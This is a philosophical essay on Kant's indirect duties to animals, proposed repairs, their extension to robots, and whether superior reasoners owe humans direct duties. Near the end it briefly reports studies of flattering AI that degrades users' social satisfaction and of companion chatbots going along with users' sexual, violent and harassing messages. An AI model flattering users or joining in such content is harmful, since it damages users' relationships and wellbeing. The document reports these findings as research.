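A man in a bad temper kicks a stray dog and breaks one of its ribs. Kant would agree with nearly everyone that the man has done wrong. But Kant has to say that the man has wronged himself, while Schopenhauer and most other people would say that he has wronged the dog.

### What the complaint is

Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, accepts most of Kant's judgments about how we should treat animals but objects to his explanation for them. On Kant's view, he writes, "it is we who are wronged, not the animals themselves". Kant holds that ignoring an animal's welfare is wrong because it misuses our moral agency, whereas Cholbi thinks it misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the animal.

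The mistake would be obvious in a case between people. A man who cheats his business partner probably becomes less honest, which is bad for him. But if someone explained what was wrong with the cheating only by this effect, the partner could fairly object that he had lost his money.

Christina Hoff, whom Müller quotes, put the complaint more angrily in 1983, calling Kant's worst failings about animals "not logical but moral". She argued that an animal's well-being seems valuable in itself, and that we may trust this intuition unless someone gives a good argument for caring only about humans. Her argument won't move a reader who lacks the intuition, but Kant can't easily dismiss it, since he wanted moral philosophy to support ordinary moral judgment.

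Cholbi and Hoff make slightly different complaints. Hoff objects that Kant gives the wrong reason, because the dog's pain should count in itself. According to *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, a creature has no moral standing if what is bad for it matters only derivatively, as when a dog's pain matters only because it upsets the owner. On Kant's theory, then, the dog has no moral standing. Cholbi adds that Kant names the wrong victim. A philosopher could accept Hoff's complaint and reject Cholbi's. For example, the loss of a great painting may be what makes slashing it wrong, but nobody thinks the vandal has wronged the painting.

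### Does it matter who is owed the duty?

Kant's defenders mostly reply that it makes no difference to the animal whether we owe our duties to it. Müller reports that Tim Hayward, Lara Denis, Barbara Herman, and Arthur Ripstein and Sergio Tenenbaum all argue that what a duty demands does not depend on whom we owe it to. If a zoo employs a keeper to look after an elephant, he owes the work to the zoo, but he has to give the elephant just as much hay and water as he would if he owed the work to the elephant.

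Ripstein and Tenenbaum distinguish what a duty is about from whose will imposes it, and they hold that only the will imposing it determines whom we owe it to. A person's own rational will can require him to spare a dog, just as it can require him to stay sober. So in their view, he can owe the duty to himself even if it is about the dog's suffering.

The defenders add that duties to oneself are not second-rate. Onora O'Neill insists that duties regarding animals are real duties, and Baranzke connects the perfect duties to oneself with Kant's account of human dignity. In the Collins notes (27:341), Kant says that duties to oneself "take first rank". Müller, following a later paper by Timmermann, reads this as a point about philosophical order. On this reading, someone who neglected all his duties to himself would be unfit to carry out any others, but a duty to oneself doesn't therefore override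 every conflicting duty to someone else.

This is a good defence against the charge that Kant lets people do as they like with animals. It doesn't answer Cholbi, who could accept all of Kant's rulings and still think they are justified for the wrong reason. Suppose a country punished people for beating their servants as severely as any other country does, but only because beating servants degrades the master. The servants would be safe but would still have reason to resent the law.

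A Kantian can answer that the servants resent the law because they understand it, whereas a dog can't understand it. That is true, but a baby wouldn't understand the law either. If the law treated hitting a baby as an offence only against the dignity of the person who did the hitting, most of us would think the law omitted the wrong done to the baby.

Müller thinks the defence also fails on its own terms, because Kant's duties regarding animals lapse wherever an animal's suffering does not affect people's moral capacities, as with the customer buying sausages. Similarly, the zookeeper's duty to the zoo to feed the elephant ends if the zoo decides that the elephant no longer brings in enough money and tells him to stop, although the elephant is as hungry as before.

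Müller illustrates how little weight these duties have by imagining land so sublime that looking at it trains our appreciation of beauty, but which people could farm to save someone from starving. Kant wants us to cultivate that appreciation because it helps us value things apart from their use to us. But it would be absurd to let a man starve to keep up the training, and Müller thinks it would also be absurd to practise sympathy on animals when a person would be worse off for it, though this doesn't weaken the ban on cruelty.

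Kant's defenders are right that a person could owe any single act of kindness either to himself or to the animal. But it doesn't follow that Kant's theory demands as much overall as a theory with duties to animals would, because the two theories give different reasons for kindness, and those reasons apply in different cases.

### Respect for the fragments of reason

Kantians who find the objection convincing have tried to repair the theory. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, sorts the repairs by how much of Kant's theory they change. He counts Wood, Timmermann and Cholbi among those who keep Kant's account of duties to people and add something about animals. They risk adding only more duties *with regard to* animals, not duties *to* them. Müller himself would change the account of duties to others in general. He risks ending up with a theory that is no longer Kantian,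 and he notes that it is trivial that Kant would have been friendlier to animals if he had held Peter Singer's views.

Allen Wood's repair starts from the Formula of Humanity, Kant's principle that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. As Müller and Timmermann report it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The formula tells us to act in ways that express respect for rational nature.
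2. Some beings that are not persons have fragments of rational nature or some of the preconditions for it.
3. How we treat those beings can express respect or contempt for rational nature, much as Christians can honour God in the way they treat his creation.
4. Animals are beings of this kind, so we have a duty not to treat them with contempt.

Wood keeps rational nature as the basic moral value but gives up Kant's assumption that we have to respect it only in persons, and with it the view that we owe every duty to some person. One attraction of Wood's position is that it covers babies, who plainly have the beginnings of reason, without presuming anything special about the human species.

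Timmermann doubts that the preconditions of reason deserve respect in a creature that will never reason. A person who loves singing needn't admire the lungs of a cow, even though singing requires lungs. Kant thought that other beings, such as angels, could be rational without animal needs, so the link between animal nature and reason is an accident of how human beings are made.

Müller has a different objection, which would apply even if animals were fully rational. Respecting a capacity doesn't always mean being kind to whoever has it. A chess player who respects her opponent's skill shows it by trying to beat him, and a hunter may admire a bear's strength and then shoot it. Müller distinguishes esteem, which recognizes someone's capacity to act morally, from concern, which makes us spare and help them. He thinks Wood argues for esteem and then assumes concern without arguing for it. Müller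 admits that morality isn't much like chess, but he is right that someone has to explain why respecting reason requires us to relieve a toothache.

Wood also gives only a partial answer to the original complaint. On his view, the man who kicks the dog has broken a duty that he owed to nobody in particular, so he still hasn't wronged the dog. The dog's pain counts because of its connection with reason, which is not what most people have in mind when they hear a dog in pain. Wood doesn't claim to settle much in practice, either. According to Müller, he thinks basic Kantian principles alone don't determine whether we may kill animals for food when we have something else to eat.

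### Animal pain within a duty to oneself

Timmermann accepts that a duty regarding an animal may be a duty to oneself, but he holds that pain wilfully inflicted on an animal has direct moral weight, as it does when inflicted on a person. He still says that twisting a dog's tail is not morally equivalent in every respect to stepping on a person's toe, even if the two hurt equally.

Timmermann reaches this conclusion through something like the Golden Rule, the principle that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. The rule is hard to apply to animals. If we may do to a cat only what it would accept, we will have to stop the vet from lancing its abscess. If we ask instead whether a human being would mind the same treatment, we are asking about the wrong kind of creature. Timmermann tentatively suggests that we imagine planning for the possibility of being reduced to our own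 animal nature. A woman who knew that an illness would destroy her reason and leave her able to feel would want doctors to keep treating her abscesses, but she would not want anyone to torment her for fun.

Timmermann's proposal keeps Kant's view that we have duties only to persons but drops his view that an animal's well-being is morally indifferent in itself. It also handles Wood's imaginary world, where torturing kittens makes people kinder, because the kittens' pain would still count against torturing them. Timmermann keeps Kant's older arguments as secondary support. They can explain, for instance, why it is ungrateful to kill an old dog after ten years of faithful service, even painlessly.

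Müller counts this as a proposal for duties to animals, but Timmermann himself suggests that treating animals humanely could be primarily a duty to the self, like truthfulness. If so, he has answered Hoff by making the dog's broken rib a reason not to kick it, but he has not answered Cholbi, because the man who kicks the dog still wrongs only himself.

It is also unclear why the duty should be one to oneself. The woman making provision for her illness is protecting her own future, which looks like prudence. A man certain of keeping his reason until he died would have nothing to provide for, so he would have to be moved by the thought of what it is like for the dog. That is a good reason, but it concerns the dog rather than himself. Timmermann also raises a practical worry about whether the state may interfere if these are duties to the self. Kant says the state can't enforce such duties,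 so a law against kicking dogs would need some other basis.

### Animal welfare as a good in itself

Cholbi traces Kant's error to his theory of value. Kant holds that only a good will is good without condition, and that everything else is good only if it stands in the right relation to a good will. Courage, for example, is good in a firefighter but makes a burglar worse. Even happiness is good only on this condition, since an impartial spectator takes no pleasure in seeing a scoundrel prosper.

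Cholbi argues that animal welfare doesn't fit anywhere in this scheme. It is not a good will, and unlike courage or money, its value doesn't depend on what anyone's will is like. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life is going well, and no human's virtue or wickedness makes that better or worse. He compares asking how the cheetah's welfare relates to the good will with asking whether Paris is north or south of the moon's Sea of Tranquility.

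Cholbi's argument rests mainly on a comparison with happiness. Kant doesn't value happiness merely as a means, but he is wary of it because pursuing it can corrupt us. In his account, people have modest natural needs and become envious, greedy and hungry for power once they live among others. Animals have natural needs too, but they are not corrupted in this way. Cholbi concludes that animal welfare is what remains of happiness once its tendency to corrupt is removed. He thinks we should treat animal welfare as an end in itself, because it is good for its own sake and does not get its goodness from anything else.

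The resulting duty is imperfect, like the duty to help other people. It requires us to make animal welfare one of our ends, but not to rescue every mistreated animal we hear about. It also limits how we may use animals. We may not make them suffer for our entertainment, or do painful experiments on them if painless methods are available. Farmers may kill animals for food but may not keep them in misery.

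Cholbi recognizes no perfect duties to animals, partly because it is odd to speak of keeping a promise to a dog. This leaves us free to trade one animal's welfare against another's. People put down sick animals, sterilize cats, cull deer to protect an ecosystem and capture members of an endangered species to study them, but few of us would accept any of this treatment for human beings. Cholbi's theory explains the difference by holding that a person has dignity, which rules out such exchanges, while an animal's welfare has only a price in Kant's sense. For the same reason, a hiker who finds a bear attacking a child may shoot the bear.

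Cholbi keeps almost all of Kant's ethics for people but gives up the claim that all value depends on the good will, which is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Kantian constructivists hold that things are valuable because rational beings confer value on them. Cholbi answers that we may have to value our own reason before we can value anything else, but it doesn't follow that everything else gets its value from our reason.

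Cholbi's main difficulty is explaining why, if the cheetah's life is good, anyone has a duty to promote it. He admits that his only argument is that moral agents ought to respond appropriately to what is good. That would satisfy a utilitarian but not Kant, who thinks that a duty has to come from the agent's own reason. Cholbi hasn't shown that a person who ignores animal welfare is being unreasonable.

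It is also unclear whether Cholbi has found a duty *to* the animal. He concedes that, on his view, animal welfare has value in its own right but the animal as such does not. An animal shelter might, for example, kill one sick dog and spend the money it saves on three healthy ones. Cholbi replies, correctly, that a duty to the sick dog can exist even if something else overrides it. But he also argues that the animal must be the victim because there is no other candidate. This assumes that every breach of duty has a victim, which Wood denies. If Wood is right, the duty to promote animal welfare might be owed to no one.

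### What the humanity formula covers

One can also argue that Kant's principle already protects animals. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, points out a problem with the usual interpretation of the Formula of Humanity. If our rationality is an end in itself and our animal nature is not, we too have only indirect moral status with respect to many of the things we do.

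On the usual reading, a person's pain matters only because of its connection with her reason, for instance because it keeps her from her work. This seems wrong. If a woman with a migraine is lying in a dark room, for the moment not deliberating or carrying out any plans, we think her husband should bring her a painkiller because her head hurts. If the pain of a rational being matters directly, even when it has nothing to do with her reason, it is hard to see why a dog's pain shouldn't matter directly too.

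Sebo concludes that Kantian ethics implies direct duties to animals. He keeps the Formula of Humanity but drops the idea that it protects only rational nature. A Kantian might reply that the woman's husband has a duty to *her*, and that her headache matters because it belongs to a person who wants it to stop. Kant accepted something like this when he denied that anyone could have a duty to a human body. The reply explains to whom the husband owes the duty, and it may be enough to preserve Kant's distinction between people and animals. It explains less convincingly why he should bring the painkiller, since the woman wants the pain to stop because it hurts.

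If Müller is right, though, Sebo and Wood are both looking in the wrong place, because the Formula of Humanity describes how a good will wills and doesn't tell us whose welfare to care about. Readers often derive concern for others from Kant's remark that a human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself. But Müller points out that people can act rationally without thinking they deserve anybody's concern. Kant's correspondent Maria von Herbert, for example, described herself as "superfluous, unnecessary".

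We also can't explain concern for people as a way of protecting their reason. Extreme misery may stop someone from thinking clearly, but beyond a certain point, making them happier doesn't make them more rational. If protecting reason were the only purpose, we would have no duty to help people who were already happy enough to think clearly, or people too miserable for our help to restore their reason.

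### Dropping mutual constraint

Korsgaard argues that animals, too, are ends in themselves, because we value our own good as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and not just as reasoners. Müller objects that animals play no part in making the duties she describes binding, and that these are therefore still only duties with regard to animals.

His own repair removes the requirement that makes this objection possible, that a duty to someone must involve necessitation by that person's will. He looks for the source of our duties to others in the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue, and Müller builds his argument from there:

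1. If reason could tell us only how to reach ends that we already had, it could never move us to act by itself. So it must supply some ends of its own.
2. Kant identifies two such ends, one's own moral perfection and the happiness of others. One's own happiness can't be a duty because everyone wants it anyway, and nobody can achieve another person's moral perfection for her.
3. Kant's particular duties to others come from the second end.
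4. So we can say that a duty is owed to someone if it is about promoting her happiness as part of that end.
5. Animals can be happy or unhappy, so people can have duties to them.

On this account, the man who kicks the dog has wronged it in the same sense that he would have wronged a child. Müller also avoids the puzzle about the Lombards and the Schlombards, because on his view two people don't have to share a law for one to owe the other something. He keeps Kant's view that each person is bound by his own reason, and most of Kant's classification of duties.

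One difficulty is that Kant probably took the two ends from his idea of the highest good, in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue. Animals have no virtue, so they might seem to have no place in the highest good. Müller borrows Cholbi's answer that happiness must depend on virtue only because happiness can corrupt a will, and an animal has no moral will to corrupt. This seems fair, though it moves some distance from what Kant wrote.

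A more serious problem is that Müller's view conflicts with our ordinary idea of owing. In the earlier example, a sister can cancel her brother's debt to her. Müller denies that anyone has this power. In his view, people who consent or forgive only tell others what their happiness requires, or change their minds about what they want. If a colleague who would love a coffee politely says that you needn't buy him one, your duty to promote his happiness still favours buying it. That may be right about coffee. But if the sister cancels the debt out of generosity, and would in fact be a little happier with the money, most of us think that her decision is enough to end her brother's duty to repay her. Müller has to say that it isn't, except so far as it changes what would make her happy.

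Stephen Darwall raises a related worry. He imagines a society where people think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless she doesn't mind, but nobody thinks she has any authority over the matter. He thinks such people treat one another as mere features of the moral landscape. Müller partly accepts this description. He says other people don't create our duties, but they are unusually active features of the landscape, because their choices help determine what would make them happy and therefore what we should do.

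Müller objects that Korsgaard's duties protect animals only through their content, but this also applies to his own account, where duties to animals rest on content too. He can reply that he says the same about duties to people, so animals are no worse off than people are. But then he has made animals our equals partly by reducing what it means to owe something to a human being.

How serious this is depends on the kind of duty. As Schopenhauer's treatment of agreements suggests, a Kantian could keep necessitation for debts and promises and use Müller's account for injuries. People can injure a baby as well as an adult, even though a baby can't release anyone from a duty. With this split, a Kantian could say that the man has wronged the dog, but would have to give up Kant's single account of what it is to owe someone a duty.

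| Repair | Whom has the man who kicks the dog wronged? | What it keeps of Kant | What it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Nobody in particular | Rational nature as the basic value | The view that we owe every duty to a person | Respecting reason need not mean being kind to creatures without it |
| Timmermann | Himself | Duties only to persons | The moral indifference of animal pain | The dog is still not the victim |
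| Cholbi | The dog, though only its welfare has value in its own right | Nearly all of Kant's ethics for people | The claim that all value depends on the good will | He has no argument from the value of welfare to a duty |
| Sebo | The dog | The Formula of Humanity | The claim that only rational nature is an end in itself | Human pain may matter because it is a person's pain |
| Müller | The dog | Duties that come from the agent's own reason, including the duty to promote others' happiness | Constraint by another's will | Nobody can release anyone from a debt |

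## The same model applied to crystals, plants and robots

In §17 (6:443), just before he turns to animals, Kant says that a propensity to destroy beautiful things in nature for no reason conflicts with a person's duty to himself. His examples are crystals and plants. Nobody can sympathize with a crystal's pain, so Kant objects instead that the destruction weakens a disposition to love something apart from any intention to use it.

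Kant doesn't consider this disposition moral in itself, but he thinks it prepares the way for morality. Svoboda finds a fuller explanation in Vigilantius's lecture notes (27:709–710). According to the notes, our need to love things outside us must not be self-serving, and we are most disinterested when we love something lifeless. A man who is fond of his horse also gets work out of it, but if he admires a quartz crystal beside a mountain path and leaves it there, he values it without thinking about what he can gain. Kant wants people to value one another in a similar way, and not merely as means.

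Kant's argument about crystals, unlike his argument about dogs, doesn't depend on a resemblance to people. He considers cruelty to animals much more directly opposed to a person's duty to himself than the destruction of plants or crystals, presumably because someone who smashes a crystal has no suffering to ignore. The duty regarding plants and crystals leaves people a good deal of freedom. They may pick flowers for medicine, since that isn't wanton destruction, and Svoboda thinks they may also hurry past a beautiful meadow.

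Timmermann asks why Kant never mentions artefacts. Slashing a painting for fun seems just as likely to weaken the love of beauty as smashing a crystal. Kant may have had a reason for leaving paintings out. In §42 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he says that a direct interest in the beauty of nature is a sign of a good soul, while experts in art are often vain. He also tells of an innkeeper who hid a boy in the bushes to imitate a nightingale with a reed, and says that nobody will listen for long once the guests discover the trick.

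If he is right, people would also lose interest in a robot nightingale once they knew what it was, so the argument about crystals would give no reason to protect it. Sympathy may be harder to lose than interest, and people might still flinch at a robot's cries after learning that it feels nothing. The modern argument for protecting robots depends on this reaction persisting.

### From the dog to the robot

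In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) considers giving robotic companions limited legal protection, similar to the laws against animal abuse. She holds that Kant's reasoning about animals "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions". In her best-known workshop, groups played for about 45 minutes with baby dinosaur robots called Pleos. She then told them to destroy the robots, and everyone refused, although they all knew that a Pleo can't feel.

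Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument in roughly this form:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and act as if they can feel, they become more likely to mistreat human beings.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat human beings.
3. So they ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

In this argument, mistreating a robot means treating it in a way that would be wrong if the robot mattered morally. The argument covers robot dogs and humanoid robots but not washing machines.

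This is the spillover reading of Kant, and anyone who wants a law against smashing robots needs it. Kant held that the state can't enforce duties to oneself, so the damage a man does to his own sympathy wouldn't justify such a law, though a danger to other people might. Flattery points out that the law would stop a man from smashing even his own robot, which property law lets him do. He also admits that if the second premise were enough to justify a ban, the law would have to forbid a third beer and perhaps police work, since both may make people treat others worse.

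The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses what he calls the "Kantian dog" as a model for how people should treat a robot that, like the dog in Kant's lecture, has no moral standing of its own. He thinks the robot has indirect standing if mistreating it might show or produce a bad character, if someone is attached to it, if people need it for some worthwhile shared activity, or if people seriously doubt whether it has standing of its own.

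Only the condition about character comes from Kant's argument about the dog. If a nurse breaks a robot that comforts an elderly patient, she wrongs the patient, much as the woman who lets her neighbour's tomatoes die wrongs the neighbour. The condition about doubt hardly seems indirect, because the doubt is about whether the robot itself matters. Coeckelbergh also says that anyone who accepts Kant's argument for dogs must, to be consistent, accept it for robots. That is true only if abusing robots affects people as abusing dogs does.

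### Does it matter that robots don't suffer?

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that people can train and become attached to both robots and animals. But they think the comparison is misleading, even on the question of how our treatment of robots affects our treatment of one another, because animals suffer and robots don't.

Flattery replies that Kant's argument depends on how ignoring a dog's pain affects people, and that ignoring a robot that acts convincingly as if it were in pain could affect them in the same way. This is a fair reply on Kant's behalf, but it also shows why so many people dislike his argument, which would work just as well if the dog felt nothing.

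Sweeney (2022) makes better use of the difference between robots and animals. People believe that a yelping dog is in pain, but they don't believe this of a yelping robot. So a man who kicks a robot dog may be getting used only to kicking things he knows can't feel, and that habit needn't affect how he treats people.

Flattery answers that our moral reactions often depend little on our beliefs. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks Spot, a robot dog, and Spot scrambles to stay upright. Many viewers were upset, though nobody thought Spot was in pain. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. Whether viewers gave the robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was.

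These reactions suggest that people still sympathise with a robot when they know it is a machine, whereas they lose interest in the false nightingale once they know it is false. They don't show that overriding sympathy in such cases weakens it. An actor playing Othello pretends to smother Desdemona every night for months, and she is far more lifelike than any robot, yet nobody expects him to become dangerous to women. Flattery could say that the actor is cooperating with the actress and taking care not to hurt her, whereas the man kicking the robot is practising indifference to something that seems to want him to stop. The difference may be important, but only evidence about people who abuse robots could establish that.

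Other critics say the argument protects robots for the wrong reason. David Gunkel, whom Flattery quotes, objects that Darling's proposal is ultimately for our sake. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, also object that applying Kant's argument to AI leaves ethics centred on human beings. This resembles Cholbi's complaint about dogs, but it is much weaker for a robot that feels nothing, because such a robot is not a victim whom Kant's argument overlooks.

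### Does behaviour towards machines carry over to people?

One experiment comes close to testing Flattery's first premise. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), about 150 people in four groups interacted with ChatGPT. One group blamed it for poor performance, and another encouraged it to feel proud. Everyone then wrote an email, without using AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test before a product rollout. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored an average of 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for emails from those who had praised it.

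The result is interesting but fairly weak (p = .032). The study compared blame with praise, so the difference may arise because praising a chatbot makes people gentler, not because blaming one makes them harsher. People who have just been complaining may also be in a bad mood, whereas Kant was worried about something longer-lasting.

The result counts slightly against the idea that people can work off their anger on machines. Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguish two possible effects of insulting a chatbot: "relief", which makes someone less likely to insult people afterwards, and "practice", which makes him more likely to. They think the evidence so far favours practice. If relief were more common, Kant's argument would give people a reason to shout at chatbots, much as it gave people in Wood's imaginary world a reason to torture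 kittens. Hardly anyone, though, would object to the conclusion about chatbots.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but it was always a simple program. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a real person.

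Participants who had knowingly played with a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second, which would reduce a 60% cooperation rate to about 42% and 53% respectively. In the first experiment, these participants were also more likely to suspect that their human partner was fake, which could explain some of the drop. The second experiment removed this difference in suspicion, and cooperation still fell. Participants in that experiment also felt less empathy towards a partner they believed to be a bot, which partly explained why they cooperated less later.

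This gives some support to Kant's assumption that people use the same sympathy with different kinds of partner, but less to a duty to treat machines well. Harrell and Traeger controlled for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game, and having played with a bot still made a difference. So the drop in cooperation doesn't seem to come from having treated the bot badly. If so, someone who wants to stay cooperative might have to spend less time with bots, and being nicer to them might not help much.

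Participants also cooperated more with the next person if their first partner had copied their previous move each time than if that partner had moved at random. This held whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. Kant's argument concerns only how we treat animals, but people who design bots may have more influence over how bots treat us than over how we treat bots.

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 1,261 participants. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but the researchers told some participants it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption they believed another person, Taylor, had written. Those who thought they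 had worked with an AI gave lower ratings, but the difference was small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the AI group would give the lower rating about 57% of the time.

Participants were also more demanding and less warm when they thought their partner was an AI. The experiment varied what people believed about their partner, not how they treated it, so it doesn't establish that they carried this manner over to Taylor. They also rated Taylor's caption immediately afterwards, so the effect might have faded within a few hours.

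Talking to AI can also have longer-lasting effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one study, which lasted three weeks, people who talked to a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions. But they weren't mistreating the AI, so the study doesn't support a ban on abusing it.

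*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit. An automatic filter found extremely harmful content in about 27% of them, and users usually started it. The chatbots went along with roughly 60 to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassment. These figures may be too high for ordinary use, since people probably post their more striking conversations. Nobody followed these users to see how they treated their families, which is the subject of Flattery's first premise.

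### What the model protects

On Kant's model, a robot can qualify for protection by resembling a creature in pain, and a crystal can qualify even without such a resemblance. Nothing has to be good or bad for either of them.

The model can also fail to protect a being that does have welfare. A carp suffocating on a riverbank doesn't scream, and an angler may watch it die without feeling any sympathy that he has to suppress. The same angler might be unable to hit a whimpering Pleo. On the weak reading of Kant's duties, he then has more reason to spare the toy than the fish, even if the fish suffers badly. The strong reading avoids this result, but only by taking into account what happens to the fish.

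Because the model depends on appearances, Flattery sensibly concludes that if lifelike robots threaten our sympathy, manufacturers should make them look less as if they can feel. The exception is when there is a good reason not to, such as a robot's usefulness in health care. This would reduce the risk more simply than giving robots rights. The same policy would be horrible for animals. A laboratory that cut its dogs' vocal cords might put less strain on its researchers' sympathy without helping the dogs.

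Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They warn against both neglecting systems that matter morally and caring for systems that don't. A system that could act on moral law would be a person in Kant's sense, and we would owe it duties directly. If it could only suffer, we would have duties only with regard to it, as with a dog. Its position might even be worse than a dog's, because it might have no face or voice.

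Suppose a company runs a program that sorts invoices and is miserable but shows no sign of it. The company also sells a toy seal that whimpers when dropped, though it feels nothing. Kant's model gives customers a reason to be gentle with the seal. It gives the company no similar reason to stop running the program, because nobody has to suppress any sympathy to leave it running. If the program started to complain, the company could follow Flattery's advice about appearances and train it to stop. But Flattery offers this advice only for machines that can't feel. To know whether the advice applies, the company would have to find out whether the program feels anything, and Kant's model gives it no reason to do so.

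## Whether a superior reasoner would owe humans only indirect duties

Kant ranked human beings above animals because humans have reason. A being from another planet, or one built by people, might exceed us in reasoning by as much as we exceed dogs. Could such a being class us as Kant classed the dog, and hold that it owes us nothing and should avoid cruelty to us only for the sake of its own character?

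### Kant's answer

Kant would have said that a superior reasoner owes humans direct duties, not only indirect ones. In the *Groundwork*, he insists that the moral law, including the ban on lying, holds for all rational beings and not only for humans (4:389, 4:408), and that every rational being exists as an end in itself. Humans satisfy both conditions of §16, since they are persons and the superior reasoner would meet them in experience. If it stands under the moral law, it therefore owes them duties directly. If it had observed us before we knew it existed, it might even owe us duties before we owed it any.

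Kant explicitly discusses superior beings in his "Conjectures" of 1786. Just after the first man claims the sheep's pelt, Kant says that man has become the equal of all rational beings, whatever their rank (8:114). Higher beings may surpass him beyond comparison in natural gifts, but that gives them no right to do as they please with him. Kant bases this equality on man's claim to be an end in himself, not on reason as a tool for satisfying desires, which a higher being would presumably use much better than we do.

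Kant had not always thought this way. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he guessed that most planets have or will have inhabitants, and that those farther from the sun are more intelligent. He reasoned that the sun's heat is weaker at a distance and can move only light, fine matter there, and that a mind depends on the matter of its body. He put humans in the middle of the scale. Borrowing lines from Alexander Pope, he imagined beings on the outer planets who would admire Newton as we might admire an ape. He also retold a satire about lice that take the beggar's head they live on for the whole world, and thought the comparison suited most people.

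Allison, in *Kant's Conception of Freedom*, stresses how different Kant's 1755 view is from his later one. The earlier view treated intelligent beings as links in the chain of nature, with no more cosmic significance than any other link. Someone who held it could easily give humans the status Kant gives dogs, because it makes rank a matter of degree. Kant later made moral status depend on whether a being has a rational nature, not on how clever it is.

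A hint of Kant's later view appears as early as 1755, when he wondered whether beings on the inner planets might be too bound to matter to answer for their actions, and beings on the outer planets too wise to sin. Only on Earth, and perhaps Mars, would beings be both liable to sin and accountable for it. He offered this as fanciful speculation, but it would mean that Newton differs from an ape in a morally important way, because Newton is accountable for what he does.

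A being with a perfectly good will would have no duties to us or to anyone else. Kant says in the *Groundwork* (4:414) that "ought" makes no sense for such a will, because it does the right thing anyway. We would be safe with this being, even though it would owe us nothing. But great intelligence doesn't make a will perfectly good. Kant also says that only a being without needs, and with power equal to its will, could be exempt from the laws that rational beings make together (4:433–434). A superior reasoner that needs food or electricity is therefore subject to those laws, as we are.

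One of Kant's arguments for the duty to help others is weaker when applied to a superior reasoner. He says that a man who decides never to help anyone can't want everyone to adopt his policy, because he may need help one day (4:423). A reasoner that could be sure of never needing help would have no such conflict. Kant has other grounds for the duty to help, and the duties not to deceive or enslave people don't depend on this argument. Still, humans could be more confident that such a reasoner would leave them alone than that it would help them.

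### A capacity that humans lack

The superior reasoner might accept that humans can reason but say that being a person requires something more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined a similar case involving visitors from another planet. As children, they pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and they say that they then go through fourteen more, which they can't explain to us. They claim that they are morally permitted to sacrifice us for their own well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they came to see this only as adults.

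Nozick points out that a later stage isn't always a better one, since senility also comes late, and he doesn't conclude that the visitors are right. Most of us believe that nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but he suggests that the true rule may forbid this only when the beneficiaries are at the same level as the person or a lower one. This possibility is more troubling because, as long as we never meet our superiors, both rules forbid the same sacrifices, so we can't use our judgments about familiar cases to determine which is correct.

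Kant can reply that he didn't arrive at his rule by generalizing from familiar cases. He thinks that persons have dignity rather than a price, and if the visitors' greater worth could outweigh ours, ours would be only a price. This shows that the visitors disagree with Kant, but it won't persuade someone who is unsure whether people have dignity in his sense.

Kant has a better reply in §16, where he excludes dogs because they lack access to moral law. The visitors would need a similar reason for thinking that a being must pass through fourteen more stages before it can obligate them. Suppose they said that only a perfectly consistent will can obligate another, and that humans contradict themselves every day. If the visitors have duties to one another, they wouldn't meet that standard either, because on Kant's view only beings who can fail to do what they ought have duties.

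The visitors could also say that they have a different law. This is harder for Kant to answer, because it revives the puzzle about the Lombards and the Schlombards, and their laws at least had the same content. If the visitors' fourteen stages led them to a law that no human could understand, it is hard to see how we and they could obligate each other. Kant has to answer that pure reason has only one law, which every rational being finds in itself. Our protection from the visitors would depend on this claim.

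Other philosophers have discussed the same possibility when writing about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genes or machines to improve people's minds. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Allen Buchanan (2009) doubts that enhancement could produce beings with a higher moral status than persons. He treats personhood as a threshold, so someone who has passed it gains no further status by becoming cleverer. He also questions whether ordinary people would lose any protection if such beings existed.

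Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, takes the possibility of a higher moral status more seriously. If our mental capacities explain why we matter more than animals, we can't assume that greater capacities could never make someone matter more than us. Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human Enhancement and Supra-personal Moral Status*, argues that Buchanan's reply fails on both points. He allows that the arrival of beings with higher status might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, but says this need not make the overall distribution of protection worse, since the new beings would be highly protected.

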